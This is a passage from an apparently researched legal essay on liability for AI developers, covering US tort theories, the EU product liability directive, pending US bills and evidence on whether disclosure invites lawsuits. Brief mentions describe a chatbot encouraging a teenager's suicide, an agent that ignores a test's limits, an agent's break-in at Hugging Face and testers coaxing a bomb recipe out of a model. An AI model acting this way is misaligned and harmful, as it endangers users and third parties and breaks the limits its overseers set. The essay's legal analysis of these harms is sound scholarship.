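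*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) is less committed to a single approach than Sharkey's earlier work. It argues that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation according to the use and the type of harm. This makes sense for a technology with uses as different as driving cars and writing poems, but a family suing over a new kind of harm would first have to argue about which rule applies. Zahra Takhshid still argues that product liability should cover language models, whether or not they are tangible (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

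Reputational harm is harder to fit into any of these schemes. In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, proposed treating a chatbot's libels as the result of defective design. Her approach could help someone like Mark Walters only if courts extended product liability beyond physical harm.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, ask whether the bad behaviour that developers find in their own tests creates any legal risk. They consider defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. They find many obstacles to liability but oppose blanket immunity, because liability depends on the technical details of how a system produces its output. Their case-by-case approach is accurate but gives developers little certainty before release.

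### Strict liability for the danger that remains

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil of Touro University Law Center says he thinks negligence overlooks the most important decision. He gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system when nobody knew how to make it safe. Strict liability would make the developer pay in either case.

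Ramakrishnan answers that a jury could find the release itself negligent, and he doubts that many judges would keep such a case from a jury. Judge Cason's ruling in *Walters* gives Weil some support, but a judge may be less forgiving when the plaintiff has evidence of carelessness and a child has died.

Other writers want to classify AI development as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, for which courts have long imposed strict liability. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares it to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land in unexpected places even when everyone is careful. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would declare the development and release of the most capable models abnormally dangerous. Under the current Restatement, the activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical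 harm despite reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A developer's statement that it can't remove a danger helps to prove the first requirement only if the danger is serious enough, and a tendency to get dates wrong in essays is not. On the second requirement, the developer would point out that many people use chatbots every day, although very few companies train them.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a model that finds security holes might help a few criminals and far more defenders. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with the model might not release it.

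His other objection concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm, and three safety programmes that it could adopt. Under strict liability the expected costs, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
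|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer can't lose more than it owns, so it does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. Negligence improves on this a little, because if courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster and would spend $50 million instead of an expected $60 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence would also give the developer an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On these figures the incentive is too weak, because even a developer that takes no precautions has an expected loss of only $100 million (2 percent of $5 billion).

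According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, he would address this problem by requiring liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and by using punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks. Suppose that a weakness causes a $10 million accident and also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, so under a simplified version of Weil's proposal, the developer would pay $110 million for the accident. That would give good reason to spend $30 million on preventing the accident to a developer that would not spend that much to avoid a $10 million loss.

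Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the accident would also tend to reduce the larger risk. Otherwise companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the catastrophic danger in place. The formula would be hard to use, since nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. It also departs from existing law, which reserves punitive damages for serious misconduct. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court barred juries from using them to punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and a court might be even less willing to allow them for injuries that nobody has suffered.

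Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. The same year, he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung described tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil rejected that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Ramakrishnan now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging and that developers need legal supervision before anyone gets hurt.

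### How much an acknowledgment should count

Renee Henson gives developers' admissions the most weight. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), she argues for strict liability because AI's creators have acknowledged that they do not know what their technology can do. On that view, an admission helps decide which rule applies, as well as what a plaintiff can prove under it. Basing the rule on the danger itself would be safer, since a company should not get a more lenient rule by keeping quiet.

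Ramakrishnan argues that a developer's records can help either side. They can show diligence, but they can also help a plaintiff prove causation and awareness of the risk, which could expose the developer to punitive damages. He adds that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it couldn't reduce the risk. That is persuasive for a model that encourages children to kill themselves, but it seems too harsh for one that occasionally misstates a fact, because the law has long accepted, as with the rabies vaccine, that a seller may knowingly offer a useful product with a reasonable risk.

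The other scholars' answers have to be inferred from their arguments. Under Weil's strict liability, victims could be compensated without an acknowledgment, though a published estimate of catastrophic risk could help a court set his version of punitive damages. For Geistfeld, an acknowledgment should protect the developer only if it reached users as an adequate warning. Sharkey's comparison with medical products suggests treating an acknowledgment like a report of side effects, which obliges the maker to improve the product or its warnings. A developer that disclosed a flaw last month would then be in a better position than one that disclosed it two years ago and did nothing. Under Abraham and Sharkey's mixed approach, the weight of an acknowledgment would depend on which rule governs the harm.

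Under Choi's professional standard, a developer's response to a known flaw would matter more than its admission of the flaw, because a court would compare that response with what competent developers did when they learned of the same flaw. Selbst's argument implies that acknowledging a flaw should not shift the blame to users, who learn from the acknowledgment that some answers are wrong but not which ones. Under Brown's approach, the acknowledgment would prove that the developer foresaw false accusations, but the plaintiff would still need to show a better design.

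Henderson and colleagues emphasize technical detail, which suggests comparing the published test with how the harmful answer came about. If testers got a bomb recipe only after hours of trickery, their report is weak evidence about a chatbot that gives unsolicited dangerous advice in response to an ordinary question.

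## The EU directive and US bills on liability and disclosure

American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) defines software as a product and treats an AI company as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless.

The EU's new product liability directive requires the 27 member states to change their own laws. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. A later correction changed the published wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

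No court has applied the new rules yet, and older products stay under the old ones. A chatbot from 2025 may come under the new law if its developer substantially modifies it. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

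### How a court decides whether software is defective

The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's phone or on the developer's servers. But it excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, which raises the same problem Judge Conway faced of separating an app's design from what it writes.

In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A developer will probably cite this case when its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The injured person can answer that a newspaper only carries advice that somebody else wrote, while the chatbot's software produces it. The new directive's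 preamble also supports liability when a manufacturer designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" and the behaviour causes harm.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer expectations test, except that the court asks what the public has a right to expect. A developer that tells everyone about a flaw may lower people's expectations without reducing the safety they are entitled to. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

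- how the developer presented the product, including its instructions;
- reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children;
- any ability of the product to keep learning after its release;
- when the product left the manufacturer's control.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so a chatbot on the developer's own servers effectively stays under the developer's control. A European family would therefore have a firmer basis for the Raines' argument that the relevant date is the date of death, not the launch date. As in California, the release of a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

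The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm. These include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage, the last of which could matter a lot for chatbots. They do not include damage to reputation, so the directive would not have helped Mark Walters.

### What a system card would prove

Suppose the developer in the opening hypothetical launches its chatbot in Germany in January 2027. In the system card, the developer reports how often the chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations and says that a fix exists. A 15-year-old is injured after such a failure.

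His lawyers do not have to prove that the developer knew of the weakness. They can use the card to show how the product behaves, and the unused fix to argue that the public was entitled to something safer. The developer could not defend itself by saying it had warned him, even if the warning had appeared on the boy's screen. A product's presentation is relevant to whether it is defective, but according to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. This is close to the American rule in comment l.

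The card may help most with getting evidence. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The published failure rate would help make the boy's claim plausible, and his lawyers could then ask for the underlying test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith warns companies that many member states do not treat in-house lawyers' messages as privileged, so companies may have to disclose those too.

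The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Article 10 offers several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

| If this is established | The court presumes | How the system card could help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | By identifying the test records to ask for |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | By revealing that the developer skipped a required step |
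| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect | Very little, since the malfunction has to be obvious anyway |
| The product is defective, and this kind of harm is typical of the defect | Causation | By describing the same kind of failure, though courts look mainly at similar cases |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | By showing how often the safeguards fail |

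The last presumption suits AI cases best, because a claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its workings make causation hard to prove. A very detailed system card could weaken the argument that proof is excessively difficult, but it would also give the claimant better direct evidence.

Under the *development risk defence*, a developer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the developer itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product. A developer that described the flaw at launch cannot use the defence, and neither can one that ran no tests if ordinary testing would have revealed the flaw.

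This defence covers flaws that a company could not have discovered, but not known flaws that it could not fix. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made that distinction under the old law in 1995, after a reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. Bottlers knew that a few bottles had hairline cracks they could not detect, and the court held that a known danger is not a development risk. A developer that calls hallucinations unavoidable therefore has no equivalent of comment k to rely on. It would have to argue that the public is not entitled to expect a model without them, which is plausible for a wrong date in an essay but much less so for advice that endangers a child.

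Article 15 of the directive, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, bars any contract term, including terms of use, that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. The victim's own fault can reduce the damages or defeat the claim, but a third party's conduct cannot. In *Benavides*, the driver's share of the fault cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds. Under the directive, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation, in whatever amount a European court set, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

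An acknowledgment could also hurt a claimant by making the time limit for suing start earlier. The three-year limit runs from the day the injured person knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A developer could argue that a family should have known of the defect once the system card was public. Few parents read system cards, so the argument is weak unless newspapers had reported the defect widely.

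### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software developer. Austria had only a ministry draft as of December 4. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the bill's proposed start date is January 1, 2027, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

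Until a country writes the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Courts in countries that miss the deadline will have to interpret their existing statutes in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Finland's draft omits the development risk defence, which Germany and most other countries that acted early keep. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing records, while Finland's lets them decide only how existing evidence is presented. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden may make the presumption for difficult cases easier to use, but doubts whether the directive allows this.

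In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a second directive, on AI and negligence. The proposal would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some for harm that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026 after members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's revival. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Green member's objection that "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers exploding chargers, and the new directive extends it to software. The withdrawn proposal mattered more for people whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job.

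### Protection from suit in return for documentation

In the EU, publishing a flaw earns the developer no protection. Two American proposals would change that.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations and failure modes. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct, or if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure.

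Lummis argues that professionals need this information to choose their tools, and that they should remain responsible for the advice they give. The bill treats a system card much like the label on a prescription drug, which a trained person reads on the patient's behalf. The bill is therefore narrow, and would not affect *Raine* or *Garcia*, where the child used the chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

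Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that advised on the draft, tentatively endorsed it. His reservations were that a company could keep its documents secret by giving up the protection, that it could redact too much by claiming trade secrets, and that 30 days is a long time if the flaw is dangerous.

A more basic objection is that the bill could leave an injured client unable to recover anything from anyone. In Selbst's example, a doctor who trusts a diagnostic program's wrong answer may not be negligent. If the developer had disclosed the error rate, the bill would make the developer immune. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

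Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a broader exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a private body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection until another body certified them.

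Ball doubts the courts, arguing that judges and juries have little technical expertise, that they rule years after the event, and that courts in the fifty states may reach different answers. On this view, a specialist body could update its standards as the technology changes and examine a model before anyone got hurt.

Developers might shop for the most lenient certifier, much as banks could choose which agency rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's answer is to threaten certifiers with revocation. That threat might be hard to carry out against a body that had certified most of the industry, because every major developer would lose its protection at once.

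Much would also depend on what counts as misuse. In the Florida State University suits, the label fits a gunman who allegedly asked for help with his weapons. But OpenAI also calls Adam Raine's conversations misuse, while his parents say he used ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it. If a certificate covered his case, his family would lose its claim no matter how much OpenAI had known. A similar California bill, SB 813, stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee in 2025.

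### Compulsory disclosure in California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information and gives them no immunity in return. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, as well as a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

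A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about these risks or how it manages them, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Suicides that happen one at a time do not count, so the statute would not have made OpenAI publish the test scores that the Raines quote. An injured person cannot sue under its disclosure rules, but a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case could still quote a published framework and try to show that the developer had not followed it.

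In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a tougher bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm, but Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that leading developers already published such frameworks and that a legal duty would stop them from cutting back under competitive pressure. Industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The opponents' most serious objection is that separate state laws would subject developers to many overlapping rules. People who want more regulation object that a developer can comply by honestly describing weak precautions.

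### Bills and statutes that change liability itself

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblymember Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming their software. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else shared the fault. The law does not require any disclosure.

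The statute therefore has a modest effect. Courts had shown little sign of accepting the excuse, and a developer can rephrase it by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The best reply to that argument is a published acknowledgment of the behavior. If a system card reports that an agent sometimes ignores the limits of a test, its developer can hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable.

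The AI LEAD Act would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025, two weeks after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also bar contract terms that waive users' rights. States could keep stronger rules.

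Under the bill, a developer would not have to warn of an open and obvious risk, but the court would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A developer could still cite published acknowledgments to argue that adults know chatbots make things up, but with a teenager it would have to overcome that presumption. The bill would not make a system card an adequate warning, so families would still argue about whether anyone had seen it.

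Durbin says that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety. The bill would also spare plaintiffs from arguing over whether a chatbot is a product, a question whose answer has so far depended on the state and the judge. Opponents of broad AI liability worry most about small developers, who cannot afford years of litigation even when they win. Like the RISE Act, this bill hasn't passed Congress and faces a January deadline.

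The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, describes it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and as of December 4 it was not law.

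The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what the liability rule might add. If the rule covered unreleased models and did not require proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would mainly have to show that the agent's actions were unintended and harmed the company. Weil's argument for strict liability supports such a rule. Ramakrishnan's objection that much of a model's benefit goes to others also applies to it. A rule limited to third parties would not help users such as Adam Raine.

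Courts would also have to decide what a developer intended. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave, so a plaintiff could prove that an action was unintended by showing that it violated the Spec. In *Raine*, OpenAI might want to argue that ChatGPT departed from its published rules. If a third party sued under the SAFE AI Act, the same argument would concede part of the claim.

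## Does liability make developers more or less candid?

A company has a reason to publish less if its own documents can help win a case against it. It also has reasons to publish more, since openness may make customers trust it and a jury think better of it. The effect of liability differs for decisions about testing for flaws, publishing the results, and fixing what was found. The threat of damages might persuade a developer to fix a known flaw but also discourage it from looking for others.

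### Why silence can be costly, and why it often isn't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that sellers would reveal even fairly bad news without a law requiring it. Suppose that four chatbots fail in 1, 2, 3 and 4 of every 100 long conversations, and that buyers know every developer has measured its own rate. If all four developers stay silent, buyers assume each has the average rate, 2.5. The best developer therefore gains by publishing its rate of 1. Buyers now assume that the other three average 3, so the developer with a rate of 2 publishes as well. The developer with a rate of 3 follows, because silence would leave buyers assuming 3.5. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 4.

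This argument works only if buyers are suspicious. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A suspicious customer would wonder why the salesman chose that chart, but many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal or withhold it. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of their opponents were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a parent choosing a homework helper gets very little of.

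Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that buyers can't take a company's silence as a sign of danger unless they know it has tested its product. In their model, each company decides whether to pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and withhold bad ones, and buyers can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that never tested. If the law makes companies disclose whatever they learn, test results are worth less to them, so fewer companies test. Either rule can be better for the public. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the results that exist, but voluntary disclosure produces more results, including good ones that buyers get to see.

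Adding negligence liability does not change this conclusion, because a company that takes proper care pays no damages and its customers still bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in the model, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk. That result applies poorly to chatbots, because no payment fully compensates a family for a child's death, and a parent who knows about a danger may be able to prevent the harm.

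Wendy Wagner, a law professor who studies toxic products, thinks American courts reward ignorance. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer never did the research, usually nobody else has either, and the claim fails. A manufacturer that does the research may give plaintiffs evidence against it, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research.

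Ignorance of a product's risks protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company. Wagner limits her argument mainly to harms that appear long after exposure, because causation is typically easier to prove when the harm is immediate. A family suing over a chatbot often has a record of the conversation, and outside researchers can test a public chatbot without the developer's help. Her argument applies better to slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, where one person's chat log is weak evidence without research on many users.

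### When ignorance pays

The hypothetical chatbot from the opening section causes three serious harms a year, each with a loss of $5 million. A fix costing $4 million a year would cut the harms to one. Suppose now that the developer has not yet tested for the flaw, and that testing would cost $1 million a year. How many victims win depends on the evidence they can get:

- If the developer never tested, 20 percent win under strict liability. Only 10 percent win under negligence, because they must also show that a reasonable developer would have tested.
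- If it tested and kept the results to itself, 50 percent win, since some of them get the results through discovery.
- If it published the results, 80 percent win.

A developer that fixes the flaw has taken reasonable care and owes nothing in negligence. Under strict liability, it still pays for the remaining failures. If a developer leaves a known flaw in place, the jury adds punitive damages, equal to twice the compensation if it hid the flaw and to the compensation itself if it told the public. The developer's expected annual costs, in millions of dollars, are:

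| What the developer does | Strict liability, every victim paid | Strict liability, victims need evidence | Negligence | Negligence with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tests, stays silent, leaves the flaw | 16 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Tests, publishes, leaves the flaw | 16 | 13 | 13 | 25 |
| Tests, fixes the flaw, stays silent | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tests, fixes the flaw, publishes | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

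If every victim gets paid, the developer does best by testing and fixing, and publishing what it finds costs it nothing. This matches a result Steven Shavell proved in 1992. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) describe it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as they should, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

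Once victims need evidence, the cheapest course for a developer is never to test, even though this causes $15 million of harm. Punitive damages don't change that. They give a developer that has tested a very strong reason to fix the flaw, but they don't apply to one that never tested. A developer that doubts it could fix any flaw it found therefore has the strongest reason not to test.

If a developer publishes a defect after fixing it, publishing adds nothing to its costs under negligence but adds $1.5 million under strict liability, because more victims of the remaining failures win their cases.

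The table also shows how strong the victims' evidence must be for testing to save the developer money. Under negligence, the developer should test if more than a third of the victims of an untested product would win, because a third of $15 million is the $5 million it would spend on testing and fixing. Under strict liability, the threshold is one half. If the law also made developers publish whatever they found, without making them test, the threshold would rise to 60 percent, which illustrates Polinsky and Shavell's worry that compulsory disclosure discourages testing.

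A duty to test changes the result. Under a reform that Wagner proposed, if a manufacturer had not done a minimum of testing, a court would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's injury unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If that let 80 percent of victims win, never testing would cost the developer $12 million, and testing and fixing would become the cheapest option. Under strict liability, the developer would still save money by keeping the results secret, so the law would also have to require publication.

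Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can properly control testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule listing particular tests for chatbots would probably go out of date much faster.

Even under strict liability, insurance can give companies a reason not to investigate their risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that a company may learn from investigating that it is expensive to insure, while an uninformed company can buy cover at an average price. An insurer could counter this by refusing to cover models that the developer had not tested.

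The percentages are invented, and the table leaves out sales. A developer that gained more than $1.5 million in business by being open would publish even under strict liability.

### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether admitting a fault leads to more lawsuits. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found a medical error. If it found no error, it explained why and defended the claim. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error*, compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change:

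| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The "after" rates for claims and lawsuits start in February 2003, when the programme was fully running. The other two "after" figures start in July 2001.

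Kachalia and colleagues are cautious about what caused the change. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and claims that never became lawsuits did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The hospital also had its own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility itself, which made it easier to admit fault without blaming a particular doctor. The researchers conclude only that a hospital can admit fault without increasing its claims and costs.

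Research in Massachusetts supports that modest conclusion. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues compared four hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that had not, in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead* describes a study of six hospitals where only 5 percent of 989 injuries and other adverse events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. The programme's median compensation payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 nationally for plaintiffs who won malpractice suits. That comparison probably overstates the programme's savings, since people who sue and win tend to have worse injuries.

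Many states tried a cheaper approach by passing apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence but do not require anyone to offer money. *Apology Not Accepted* (Commins, 2019) reports that 39 states had passed such laws over two decades. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi) tested the laws with one insurer's data on 90 percent of the practitioners in a single specialty. The laws had no substantial effect for practitioners who regularly performed surgery, but they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for the others.

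The likely explanation is that surgical patients already know something might go wrong, while other patients may first learn of a mistake from the apology. A patient who can't quote the apology in court can still hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. The researchers could not count the apologies, so they had to assume that the laws made doctors apologise more (Vanderbilt University, 2017). Other economists have found that the laws led to faster settlements and smaller payments after severe injuries, so the laws' effect remains in dispute.

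A law that barred system cards as evidence might protect developers less than they expect, because plaintiffs could still read the card, learn what to look for and prove the flaw from chat logs.

Under the Michigan programme, the hospital told patients about specific mistakes in their care and offered compensation. Publishing a system card is different because it discloses general weaknesses to the public, with no offer of compensation. A developer would be following Michigan's example if it investigated a harmful conversation, told the family what had gone wrong and offered to pay them.

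### Confidential safety reports in aviation and medicine

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system to encourage people to report mistakes. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except after accidents and crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports. Although the system protects employees from the regulator,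 it doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by the families of crash victims.

Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can see the reports. A federal court in Florida protected some of them in 1997, in litigation over an American Airlines crash in Colombia. A federal court in Kentucky refused to protect such reports in 2008, after a Comair crash in Lexington, noting that Congress had not created a privilege for them.

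In medicine, Congress created a legal privilege for error analysis through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a specialist safety organisation, and an injured patient generally can't get that analysis. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record or information that the hospital keeps for other purposes, so the patient can still prove what happened. Florida voters, by contrast, gave patients a state constitutional right in 2004 to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the state's supreme court held in 2017 that the federal Act did not override that right.

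A similar law for AI might protect a developer's discussion of why a safeguard failed but leave chat logs and failure rates available as evidence. It is hard to know how much more developers would write down. Flying became much safer after confidential reporting began in 1976, but better equipment and training contributed, so the safety record does not prove that confidential reporting works.

### Meta's research on teenagers

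Among technology companies, Meta has the longest experience of having its own safety research used as evidence. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

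Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, and their complaints relied heavily on its internal research. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about a young user. In August Meta agreed to a settlement that Bernard and Hendrix call "landmark", and they suggest it made attorneys general more eager to sue other technology companies. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over what jurors should hear in further California trials, including alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

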